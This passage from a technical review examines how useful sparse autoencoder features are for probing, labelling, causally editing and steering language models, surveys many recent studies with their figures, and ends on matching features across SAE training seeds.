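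They recorded Gemma-2-9B's layer 20 activations on the last token of each prompt. For the SAE probes, they ranked features by the difference in mean activation between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to those. They trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on the main axes of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

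Kantamneni and colleagues choose the best method on validation items and record its AUROC on separate test items, because with so many methods, an SAE probe could do best on the test items by chance. They make this selection once from the baselines alone and once with the SAE probes added. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the test AUROC.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then cut the training set to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent. The procedure chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but they brought no meaningful average gain at any setting. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels. This makes the validation items unreliable, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic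 regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average. They repeated these tests on Llama-3.1-8B with a different family of SAEs and again found no advantage.

In a blog post on an earlier stage of the project, lead authors Subhash and Josh argued that probing was a real use for SAEs. They later changed the title and added a note that the results had become "substantially more negative".

### Why some studies favour features

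Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE features beat raw activations. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found the same in 2024, by a small margin, when they classified text about bioweapons. Both groups pooled features over all the tokens in a prompt. Gallifant and colleagues compared them with raw activations from the last token only, so the feature-based classifiers used information taken from more tokens. Bricken and colleagues pooled the raw activations too, by taking the maximum of each dimension, but individual dimensions of a residual stream have no particular meaning, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling raw activations this way works poorly.

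A fairer baseline learns which tokens to read. Kantamneni and colleagues used an attention probe, which learns two vectors, $q$ and $v$:

$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_{u} e^{\,q \cdot x_u}} .$$

Here $x_t$ is the residual vector at token $t$. The vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ measures the property at that token. On a random sample of datasets, last-token SAE probes beat last-token baselines 2.2 per cent of the time. Pooling the SAE features raised this to 19.6 per cent, and adding the attention probe to the baselines cut the rate to 8.7 per cent. These percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the counts must be small, although the paper gives the sample as 60 datasets.

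This doesn't settle every disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that the studies also use different classifiers and different ways of selecting features, and that nobody has isolated the effect of each difference.

### Later comparisons

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations generated from known features, which removes the label noise that could explain their weaker results on real datasets. Linear probes averaged an F1 score of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, and the best SAE reached about 0.88. F1 is high only if a detector catches most true cases and raises few false alarms. Part of the gap reflects the value of labels, because the probes learned from correct labels and the SAE had none.

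It is also unclear how much of an SAE probe's accuracy comes from what the SAE has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with some of their parts frozen at random values scored only 3 to 8 per cent below fully trained ones when a probe could use five features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), a random projection with a matching number of active features scored 0.744 on a standard probing benchmark. Shuffling a real SAE's decoder directions left the score unchanged within noise, because a probe uses only the encoder. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found meaningful features, and no evidence about its decoder directions.

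Wrong answers in mathematics are a partial exception. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) examined failed solutions by two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to distinguish problems that the model almost never solves from problems where one step ruined a promising attempt. Their classifier used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates one sublayer's computation with sparse features. It beat the best baseline that used no internal activity by 0.055 AUROC on the larger model and 0.049 on the smaller, and the same classifier did worse on raw activations. But the transcoder's output was 40 to 64 times as wide as the raw activations, and Subhnil and colleagues suspect that width explains part of the gain. They didn't test a random encoding of the same width.

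They also compared a raw-activation probe with a classifier that used only properties of the written solution, such as sentence counts and signs of backtracking. The probe scored 0.81 on both models at predicting whether the final answer was right, and the text classifier scored 0.78 and 0.77. Even raw activations may therefore add little to what an evaluator can learn from the output.

For rare behaviour, how a probe is trained may matter more than whether it uses features or raw activations. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained several kinds of probe to detect spam and dishonest answers, using one to ten positive examples. Using all the available negative examples, instead of only as many as there were positive ones, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average.

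### Whether a predictor survives a new dataset

If a feature tracks an abstract concept, it should carry over to new material better than a probe fitted to one dataset. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested this with answerability, meaning whether the model has the information it needs to answer a question. The researchers used 2,000 examples from SQuAD to search for features. SQuAD pairs questions with passages, some of which don't contain the answer. The model was an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2, and each SAE had about 131,000 features.

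On held-out SQuAD questions, the best single features were about 80 per cent accurate and a linear probe about 90 per cent. The researchers then tried both, without retraining, on four other datasets. At layer 31, the results were as follows:

- *IDK* has short passages with questions in the SQuAD style. A few of the top features matched the linear probe.
- *Equation* gives the values of some variables and asks for a result that may involve an unknown one. Several features did well, and so did the probe.
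- *Celebrity* asks the age of a famous actor or of a person with an invented name. A few features did fairly well, while the probe did badly.
- *BoolQ* asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. The SQuAD features did badly.

When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found single features with over 80 per cent accuracy for each one, including better features for BoolQ than the search on SQuAD had found. The search on SQuAD could not identify these features because a feature's score there doesn't show whether it will transfer. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did not improve on the best single feature.

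The main results use each feature's value before the encoder applies its threshold. This value is a weighted sum of the residual vector's entries, so each feature is a linear probe whose direction the SAE learned without answerability labels. The experiment therefore compares a direction fitted to 2,000 labelled questions with the best of the SAE's 131,000 directions. Using the values after the threshold left fewer relevant features but led to the same conclusions.

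The linear probe was also unreliable. When Heindrich and colleagues retrained it on ten random training splits, they got very similar directions, but accuracy on the new datasets varied strongly. Presumably the new datasets vary along directions that SQuAD barely constrains, so small differences between the probes matter there. A single probe's score on a new dataset therefore depends partly on the random training split, and so does any comparison between that probe and a feature.

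*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a geometric reason why linear probes can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. Suppose three concepts have directions spaced evenly around a circle in a plane, and a probe learns to detect concept 1 from positive examples where concepts 1 and 2 are active together and negative examples where concepts 2 and 3 are. The natural boundary runs halfway between the two groups. When concepts 1 and 3 occur together at equal strength, their sum lies exactly on that boundary, so the probe can't detect concept 1. The paper reports that SAEs also fail on new combinations, because the dictionaries they learn don't recover the right directions.

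Kantamneni and colleagues traced one such failure to a single feature. The feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French translations. They then had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French. The label was accurate for the text used to produce it but omitted the feature's dependence on one language.

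### When the prediction is good and the label is wrong

The supposed reasoning features that Ma and colleagues tested are decent predictors. In their main experiments, the 100 best features for each combination of model, layer and dataset had an average Cohen's $d$ of 0.68 to 1.04. If activations were normally distributed, that would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.68 to 0.77 for a single feature. Token insertion tests whether these features respond to reasoning itself.

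Adding "wait" to a news story doesn't turn it into a chain of thought, so a feature for reasoning shouldn't respond much. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features did respond, but this counts any feature whose activation rose by a $d$ of as little as 0.2, at which the activations on the two sets of passages overlap almost completely. In the main experiments, 23 to 66 per cent of the features showed a large effect, with a $d$ of at least 0.8. The evidence that these features detect words is therefore strong for some of them and weak for others.

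For the remaining features, the language model's counterexamples had to meet fixed thresholds. A non-reasoning passage had to activate the feature to half of its maximum, and a paraphrase of real reasoning had to lower the activation to below 5 per cent. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The standard is strict, and many features with uncontroversial labels might also fail it.

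A feature can predict well under a wrong label because the label covers more text than the predictions were tested on. For example, a feature labelled "reasoning" may detect only the word "wait". It predicts reasoning well in text where the two occur together, but fails where one occurs without the other. If an evaluator uses this feature to check whether a model reasons before it answers, a model that reasons without saying "wait" will seem not to reason, and the feature's good score on the original data will not reveal the error. A probe trained on raw activations from the same passages could learn the same shortcut.

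### Discovery instead of detection

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) accepts most of the negative results but argues that they come from the wrong kind of task. In a probing test, the researcher chooses a concept in advance and tests which method detects it best. A researcher who has labelled examples has little reason to use an SAE, because its reconstruction loses information. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept matters and wants a list of candidates.

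Their main example is a study by Movva and colleagues of what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines and selected the features that predicted engagement. A language model then described the concept behind each feature, and each description became a hypothesis that headlines containing that concept receive more engagement. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models, word counts or asking a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

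An unreliable feature does less harm here, because the researcher needs it only to suggest a concept. People or a language model can then label which headlines contain that concept, and the researcher can test the labels against the clicks without using the activations again. The labels will still be right even if the feature misses half of the relevant headlines.

The same check works when features are joined with test results. In the GPT-2 audit, the leading feature was labelled "cryptographic keys". None of the prompts is about cryptography, so a column marking that concept would be constant and predict failure no better than chance. The label therefore fails the check. The results support the simpler label "keys", since a text search for that word predicted failure as well as the feature did.

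### What a name adds to an equally accurate probe

An evaluator can also work out what an ordinary probe detects by looking at the text where it scores highest. One of the 113 datasets mixes human writing with text from ChatGPT, and a single feature that fired mainly on punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the AI text more often ended in a full stop and the human text in a space, an accident of how the dataset was assembled. They then ran a logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and the tokens where it scored highest also pointed to punctuation.

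This weakens the case for discovery with SAEs, because the baselines that Peng and colleagues list for the headline study don't include a trained probe interpreted in this way. But a probe has only one direction, so its top-scoring passages tend to reveal one dominant pattern, while a feature-based predictor can suggest several that the evaluator can check separately. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), found this trade-off in Gemma 2 models. The SAE probe was less accurate than the raw probe, but it put nearly all its weight on a few features, while the raw probe spread its weight over thousands of dimensions.

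The labels of individual features still need checking. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An evaluator who trusted that label would have dismissed a good feature. Another feature identified headlines from the Obama years with an AUROC of 0.782, but it responds to strings of numbers, so its result may depend on a quirk of the dataset.

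Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a feature for ungrammatical text often did not match the official labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and that the feature seemed to be correct. They had three language models label 1,000 sentences, and the majority label differed from the official one for 25 per cent of them. Measured against the majority labels, the feature had about the same overall accuracy as a probe trained on raw activations with the official labels, but it was considerably more accurate on the sentences where the two sets of labels differed.

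This is probably because the SAE learned the feature's direction without seeing the labels, so it couldn't learn the mistakes in them. But if the two predictors are equally accurate overall, the feature must do worse than the probe on the sentences whose labels were right. The three models may also have made mistakes, since linguists who checked the dataset when it was created disagreed with only 13 per cent of its labels. The feature is useful here for finding labels that a person should check, which are those where it and the probe disagree.

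## Causal influence: whether changing a feature changes the behaviour

A feature that predicts errors may play no part in producing them, and researchers have to edit it to find out. Nourbakhsh and colleagues did this for multiple-choice questions. They narrowed 81,304 features that helped to predict the model's behaviour down to 55 and edited those one at a time. Editing them in the question and the answer options shifted the model's preferences slightly more than editing random features in the same way, but it introduced about as many errors as it corrected.

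### Three ways to edit a feature

The edit $r' = r + (\tau - a)\,d$ moves a feature's activation from $a$ to a target $\tau$ along its decoder direction $d$. Three choices of $\tau$ are common:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{ablation } (\tau = 0):\quad & r' = r - a\,d \\
\text{mean replacement } (\tau = \mu):\quad & r' = r + (\mu - a)\,d \\
\text{steering } (\tau = a + \lambda\sigma):\quad & r' = r + \lambda\sigma\,d
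\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's activation over a set of prompts, and $\lambda$ sets the steering strength.

Ablation tests whether the model depends on a feature for a particular prompt. If ablating the feature changes the answer more than a control edit does, the feature had some influence. If the answer stays the same, the feature may still matter. Suppose either of two features is enough to raise the logit of the wrong answer by 1. Removing both lowers the logit, but removing only one changes nothing, so a researcher who ablates them one at a time would conclude that neither has any effect. The failed ablation of the "keys" feature in the GPT-2 audit doesn't rule out this kind of redundancy.

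Mean replacement sets a feature to its average activation, removing only the variation specific to the prompt. This suits features that are active on almost every prompt, for which zero would be an unusual value. For a rare feature, it is nearly the same as ablation because the mean is close to zero. For example, a feature with an activation of 10 on 0.13 per cent of prompts and zero on the rest has a mean of only 0.013. Like ablation, mean replacement can miss a feature's causal role when redundant features produce the same effect.

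Steering tests whether a push along the decoder direction is enough to change the output. It works even on prompts where the feature is inactive, so a positive result doesn't show that the model normally uses the feature to produce the output. A strong push can also move the residual vector outside the range that later layers handled in training, and the output may then change because the model is malfunctioning. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, steered Gemma 2 models towards refusing requests and had to discard about 24 per cent of the results at layer 20 because the text was too short, repetitive or incoherent. At layer 24 of the smaller model, the same nominal strengths pushed about 2.5 times as hard as at layer 22, and so much of the output collapsed that they excluded layer 24 from their main analysis.

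### Predicting errors on multiple-choice questions

Nourbakhsh and colleagues studied the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. They used public SAEs from the Gemma Scope 2 collection at two layers of each model, in sizes of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. The questions came from eight datasets covering common sense, school science, academic subjects, medicine, popular misconceptions and fact-checking.

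They asked each question in many versions. Three prompt templates label the options as "A.", "(A)" or "A:" and end with different cues. The options appear in their original order and in three reshuffled ones. The model gives only a letter, reasons before giving a letter, or gives a letter and then explains it. These variations produced almost 1.5 million prompts. None of them affects which answer is true, so a feature that tracks the model's knowledge of the subject should respond similarly to every version.

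When the models gave only a letter, the smaller one was right on 43.8 per cent of test prompts and the larger on 58.6 per cent, averaged over the datasets. Few of the errors were near misses. The models gave at least 70 per cent of the probability to a wrong letter on 52.0 and 39.3 per cent of prompts, which is more than nine in ten of their errors. In terms of the margin between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one, such an error is at least

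$$\left|\ln\frac{0.30}{0.70}\right| \approx 0.85$$

below zero, so an edit has to raise the margin by at least 0.85 to repair it.

The features did predict errors. A classifier using up to 1,000 features from the final prompt token separated wrong from right answers on held-out questions with a mean AUROC of 0.715. Dataset averages ranged from 0.630, for checking factual claims without evidence, to 0.865, for choosing between a supported and an invented answer. A classifier scored only 0.569 with features from the question text alone and 0.662 with features from the block of options. The final-token features also explained more of the variation in how widely the model spread its probability over the letters (a median of 28.5 per cent) than in the margin (11.7 per cent). They may therefore partly reflect the model's uncertainty rather than which answer it gets wrong.

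### Screening out artefacts

A feature can predict errors because it responds to the letter A or to a template on which the model happens to do badly. To find such features, Nourbakhsh and colleagues measured how much of a feature's variation a property of the prompt explains:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_c n_c\,(\bar A_c - \bar A)^2}{\sum_i (A_i - \bar A)^2}.$$

Here $A_i$ is the feature's activation on prompt $i$, $\bar A$ is its mean over all prompts, and $\bar A_c$ is its mean over the $n_c$ prompts in category $c$. The result is 0 if the categories explain nothing and 1 if they explain everything. Each feature gets four artefact scores:

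- The *letter* score is $\eta^2$ for the letter of the correct answer, after subtracting the feature's mean for each combination of question and template. It is high if the feature is more active whenever the correct answer is, say, A.
- The *template* score is $\eta^2$ for the template, after subtracting the mean for each combination of question and answer order.
- The *order* score is the share of variation that remains among prompts with the same question and template, which differ only in the order of the answers.
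- The *text* score is the feature's strongest association with properties such as the length of the text, the number of options, the topic or the wording.

They converted each of the four scores to a percentile among the features tested in the same setting and took the highest percentile as the feature's artefact risk. A feature failed if its risk was above 0.80 in any setting that had contributed evidence for it.

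This limit is relative, so failing it doesn't prove that an artefact explains the feature. If the four scores were independent, a feature would have a $0.8^4 \approx 41$ per cent chance of passing in a single setting, even in a dictionary with no serious artefacts. Nourbakhsh and colleagues caution that the score is not a probability of contamination.

| Stage of selection | Features left |
|---|---|
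| Some evidence of predicting errors, margin or uncertainty | 81,304 |
| Low artefact risk and consistent evidence from at least two datasets | 2,205 |
| Strongest predictive evidence among these | 300 |
| Decoder direction bears on the choice of answer | 55 |

Features also had to be active on at least 100 prompts in some setting and on fewer than 95 per cent of prompts in every setting. For the last step, the researchers used direct logit attribution, which estimates how much a feature adds to the margin without passing through any later layer:

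$$C = A\; d \cdot (u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Each $u$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of that answer's letter. A positive $C$ favours the correct answer, and a negative $C$ favours the strongest incorrect answer. The researchers kept features with large effects in a consistent direction, as well as some with large effects that changed direction. After these steps, 26 of the 55 features still had a tag for a possible artefact or for a pattern of meaning or formatting.

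### What the edits changed

For each feature, Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected up to ten test prompts on which it was most active. They edited the feature at every token of the question, at every token of the options or at the final prompt token, depending on where they had found it. They tested five edits separately on each prompt: ablation, mean replacement, and steering by one, two and four standard deviations. As a control, they made the same edits to randomly chosen active features.

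| Where they edited | Mean absolute change in margin: selected | random | Wrong answers corrected: selected | random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.158 | 0.135 | 0.170% | 0.013% |
| Options | 0.216 | 0.159 | 0.209% | 0.111% |
| Question and options pooled | 0.187 | 0.146 | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Final prompt token | 0.154 | 0.237 | 0.159% | 0.347% |

The selected features did better than the random ones on both measures for the question and options together, and the 95 per cent intervals for both differences exclude zero. But the typical change of 0.187 is far below the 0.85 needed to correct a confident error, which helps explain why the model rarely changed its answer.

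The correction rates also depend on very few cases. Of the 41,280 edits to selected features in the question and options, 35 turned a wrong answer into the right one. Those 35 came from only 14 combinations of feature and prompt, since the same combination could succeed under several edits. Edits to the random features succeeded 8 times, each from a different combination. Edits to the selected features also turned 36 right answers into wrong ones.

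Part of the advantage in margin change also comes from differences in the edits and prompts. When the researchers adjusted for edit size, the number of edited tokens, the original margin and similar factors, the pooled difference fell from 0.041 to 0.021 (interval −0.006 to 0.048). For the options alone, the difference remained clear at 0.049 (0.014 to 0.084).

At the final prompt token the result reversed, and random features moved the margin more than the selected ones. The model is about to produce a letter at this point, so the most influential features may well be those that respond to letters and answer formats, which the artefact screen was designed to remove. However, only 20 of the selected features were eligible for testing there, and their corrections came from a single combination of feature and prompt.

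The direction of the effects is a more serious problem for a causal account of the errors. Editing the selected features in the question changed the margin by an average absolute amount of 0.158, but the signed average was +0.002. For edits in the options, the signed average was −0.005, so the edits moved the model towards the correct answer about as much as away from it. The mean change rose from 0.164 with steering at one standard deviation to 0.268 at four, but the effect grew at every step in only 51.8 per cent of cases.

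The effects also did not reliably keep their direction when Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed the template or the order of the answers, and the selected features were not detectably more consistent in this respect than random ones. If a feature represented a mistaken belief about the subject, removing it should help whether the options are labelled "A." or "(A)". They conclude that these features affect how answers compete in a particular context and are not the mechanism behind the errors.

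Using the answer key to locate features didn't help either. The researchers selected another 22 features from the text of the correct option and the strongest wrong option. Editing these features corrected 6 answers and introduced 14 new errors.

### A larger effect without better answers

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested an adapted version of HalluSAE, a method for detecting hallucinations with SAE features. They ranked features by direct logit attribution at the final prompt token and trained a classifier on the top 100, separately for each of the 32 combinations of dataset, model and SAE size. The classifiers predicted errors with a mean AUROC of 0.775. Classifiers that started from 100 random active features reached 0.761, so selecting features by attribution improved prediction only slightly.

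Together, these classifiers used 711 different features, many of which appeared in several classifiers. Of these features, 679 (95.5 per cent) exceeded the artefact limit in every setting where a classifier used them. None of the 711 was among the audit's 300 shortlisted features. Editing a matched number of HalluSAE features changed the margin by an average of 1.760 in either direction, more than eleven times the figure for the audit's selected features at the same token. But the correction rate was only 0.332 per cent, not clearly different from the rate for the selected features or the random ones. On average, the edits moved the margin 0.275 away from the correct answer.

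The comparison is hard to interpret because the median HalluSAE feature was active on 58 per cent of prompts, compared with 0.13 per cent for the selected features. The researchers measured steering strength in standard deviations, which are much larger for common features. For a feature whose activation is 10 whenever it is active, the standard deviation is about 4.9 if it is active on 58 per cent of prompts and 0.36 if it is active on 0.13 per cent. At the same nominal strength, the edit to the common feature would be more than 13 times as large. The larger margin changes may therefore come partly from larger edits.

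How often a feature is active probably affects the artefact screen too. A feature that is active under only one of the three templates, and for only one question in a thousand, depends entirely on the template. Yet its template score is about 0.001, because for nearly all questions it is inactive under every template. A common feature that depends much less on the template can easily score higher. The 95.5 per cent failure rate shows that HalluSAE's features vary strongly with the form of the prompt, but a fair comparison would need features that are active about equally often.

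### Whether the effects of features add up

All of these edits changed one feature at a time. If features mostly work in combination, editing them individually would miss much of their influence. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) measured how well the effects of individual features predict their joint effect.

For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one token. They kept the contributions of a subset $S$ of these features and removed the rest. They then recorded the model's response, $g(S)$, which was usually the logit gap between a right and a wrong continuation. Everything else in the residual vector stayed the same, including whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. An additive model predicts the response from a constant and one number for each feature kept:

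$$a(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i .$$

The SAE additivity residual, or SAR, is the share of the response's variance that the best additive model leaves unexplained when every subset is equally likely:

$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_S\!\left[(g(S) - a(S))^2\right]}{\operatorname{Var}_S(g(S))} .$$

$\text{SAR}_2$ is the same quantity for a model that also has a number for every *pair* of features kept together.

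For the two redundant features from earlier, the response is 0 if both are absent and 1 otherwise. The best additive model predicts 0.25 with neither feature, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both. Its mean squared error is 1/16 and the variance of the response is 3/16, so $\text{SAR}_1$ is 1/3. A pairwise model fits perfectly by adding 1 for each feature and subtracting 1 when both are present, so $\text{SAR}_2$ is 0.

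Ma, Mei and Sala tested Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six behaviours: copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, identifying an indirect object and comparing numbers. This gave 18 settings. Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, so for each prompt the researchers sampled 384, fitted the predictive models on 256 of them and tested the predictions on the other 128.

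The effects were close to additive. The median $\text{SAR}_1$ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so a sum of individual effects accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variance in every setting. These figures come from fairly late layers. In Mistral-7B, for instance, the residual for name copying was 0.177 at layer 8, compared with 0.020 at layer 24. The method can't detect redundancy between one of the 16 features and the rest of the dictionary, because the other features stay in place.

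Additivity could be a property of the model's later layers, unrelated to the SAE. To check, the researchers replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them, made by rotating the coordinates. The mixtures cover the same part of activation space and add up to the same total. The SAE's own features had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 settings. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was 0.022 for the features and 0.120 for the mixtures. In two settings the difference was small, and for number comparison in Mistral-7B (0.065 and 0.066) the features had a lower residual than the typical rotation on only 54 per cent of prompts. The SAE's directions are therefore usually better units for describing an effect than arbitrary directions in the same space.

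Pairwise terms improved the predictions further. The rank correlation between predicted and measured responses, which is 1 if the model puts every subset in the right order, rose from an average of 0.978 to 0.996 and went up in all 18 settings. Extra terms nearly always help a model fit, so the researchers also tried replacing the 120 pairs with 120 random groups of three features. In every setting, the pairwise model predicted held-out subsets better than the typical model with random groups of three.

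Steering was much less additive. Ma, Mei and Sala took the 16 published steering features for Llama-3.1 8B that correlated most positively with performance on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They switched on 1,024 combinations of these features and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions. The additive model left 64 per cent of the variance unexplained, and its rank correlation with measured accuracy was only 0.587. Adding pairwise terms improved these figures to 39 per cent and 0.779, although the rank correlation fell in 4 of the 14 subject areas, including law and mathematics.

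The difference could have several causes. Each of the 16 features belongs to a different layer, so steering one changes the activations that later ones act on. Accuracy changes only when an edit flips an answer, while a logit gap changes smoothly. The size of the edits may matter too, since halving the size of the removed contributions in the ablation experiments usually made the effects more additive. Someone who steers with several features can't assume that features that work well individually will work well together.

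### Features that detect and features that steer

Researchers usually choose which features to steer by how strongly their activity correlates with the desired behaviour. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well such features work. They had ten AI agents search SAEs with 131,072 features, trained on Gemma-2-9B-IT, to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts, including Portuguese text, earnings reports and descriptions of clinical symptoms. The agents could write test sentences and see which features responded, but couldn't try steering before submitting an answer.

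Tan and colleagues then gave each submitted feature a selectivity score and a steering score, both out of 100. The selectivity score measures how well the feature separates texts with the concept from similar texts without it, using an AUROC rescaled so that guessing scores 0. For the steering score, another language model rated how much of the concept appeared in the steered output. From this rating they subtracted either the rating for the unedited output or the rating for output produced by a push of the same size in a random direction, whichever was higher.

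The best agent scored 92.91 on selectivity, close to the 98.92 of reference features chosen by experts. The best steering score by an agent was 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the reference features. The agents did worse on steering partly because some of the reference features came from public collections of features already used for steering. But even the reference features, which detected their concepts almost perfectly, scored little more than half the maximum on steering.

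A feature with fairly weak activations can also steer well. For Portuguese, the agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that was far less prominent on Portuguese text than the reference feature but had a slightly higher steering score (88.75 against 85.00). Four other agents chose features that had no steering effect on any of the six instructions the researchers examined closely.

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, asked whether the top-ranked features make the best set for steering. They ranked features by their link with a behaviour, using four published methods, including the difference in mean activation. The tasks were to make a model's text less toxic, change the text's sentiment and control how the model handles conflicts between its own knowledge and the prompt. Increasing the number of features from 100 to 1,500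 improved steering at first, but the gains then levelled off or reversed.

They also made 32 sets of features by keeping the top 50 and replacing the next 50 with a random choice from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these sets steered better than the original top 100, but the best of 32 could do so by chance, which weakens this evidence.

Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features. Some of these may rank high and others low, even if all would be useful for steering. Their method therefore starts with a smaller core of high-ranking features and adds those with the most similar decoder directions, giving less weight to less similar ones. On Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, this raised the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method, with a mean gain of 1.4 percentage points. The gain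 was significant in 17 of the combinations, at a lenient threshold of $p < 0.1$. The largest gain was on detoxification with Llama-2-7B, from 80.80 to 85.30 per cent.

In a separate comparison, adding similar features to the core worked better than adding random ones from the same pool, so similarity seems to help. But the neighbours aren't always related in meaning. For detoxification, the closest neighbour of one high-ranking feature, labelled "medical test results", was a feature for punctuation marks. The small average gain suggests that missing neighbours explain only part of the gap between detection and steering.

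Khan and colleagues steered models along similar decoder directions, using features that were active more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and that had some effect on the model's output. For each feature, they found the smallest steering coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 12 of the 100 features never reached this threshold, and the rest needed coefficients between 2 and 10. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, 46 of 100 never reached it. Features that had all passed the same activation test therefore differed widely in how easily they could steer the model.

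Khan and colleagues found that features in crowded parts of the dictionary were easier to steer with. They measured crowding as the mean cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. More crowded features tended to need smaller steering coefficients, with a rank correlation of −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and −0.288 at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Across the main Gemma conditions, a predictor based on crowding and two related measures separated easy features from hard ones with an AUROC between 0.610 and 0.822.

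This probably happens because steering along one direction also pushes the model along similar ones. Khan and colleagues found that the neighbours of easily steered features pointed towards refusal about 3.4 times as strongly as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. If so, a successful steering test doesn't show that the chosen feature is responsible by itself, since its neighbours may have caused much of the effect.

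The evidence comes only from refusal, and the keyword search used to count refusals missed 42.5 per cent of them in a check. In Qwen3-8B, crowding was unrelated to the required coefficient among the features that could reach the threshold.

A crowded feature might also disturb behaviour unrelated to the target. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tested whether researchers can predict such problems before they steer. Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Duan used two measures. The first was stability, the average cosine similarity between a feature's effect on the logits in each context and its mean effect across contexts. The second was the number of features at a later layer that also changed, relative to the size of the effect on the logits.

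Duan then predicted both measures from properties that can be computed without steering, such as crowding, which features tend to be active together and how broadly a decoder direction affects the logits. These properties predicted the side effects better than the frequency or strength of the feature's activity did, although the signal was weak in Gemma-2-2B. When Duan used the predictions to choose features for new contexts, the choices were better on both measures in GPT-2 small. In Pythia-70M they were reliably better only on stability, and in Llama-3.1-8B only on the number of other features disturbed. The most useful predictor also differed between models, so a rule for choosing features that works with one model and SAE needs to be tested again on another.

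## Sameness across SAE seeds: how far two dictionaries agree

Each link described so far depends on a particular trained dictionary. To check whether it still holds when the SAE is retrained with a new seed, a researcher needs a rule for recognising the same feature in the new dictionary.

### Pairing up two dictionaries

If we shuffle the features of a trained SAE, moving each encoder row together with its decoder column, the weight matrices look quite different but the reconstruction of every input stays exactly the same. Because of this permutation symmetry, a sensible comparison has to give the original and shuffled SAEs a perfect score.

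The usual comparison uses the cosine similarity between decoder directions:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d'_j\rVert} .$$

The cosine similarity between feature $i$ of the first SAE and feature $j$ of the second is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each feature the partner with the highest cosine similarity, so several features can share a partner. One-to-one matching gives every feature a different partner and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm can find without trying every permutation.

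For example, take two features from each dictionary, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour matching sends both A1 and A2, from the first SAE, to B1 in the second. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because the cosines of those pairs total 1.20 and those of the alternative pairing total only 1.00. If a feature counts as shared at a cosine of 0.7 or more, both A features are shared under nearest-neighbour matching, but only A1 is under one-to-one matching. This could happen if the first SAE had split a concept between A1 and A2 that the second represents with B1 alone.

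A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so "shared" leaves room for a fair amount of difference.

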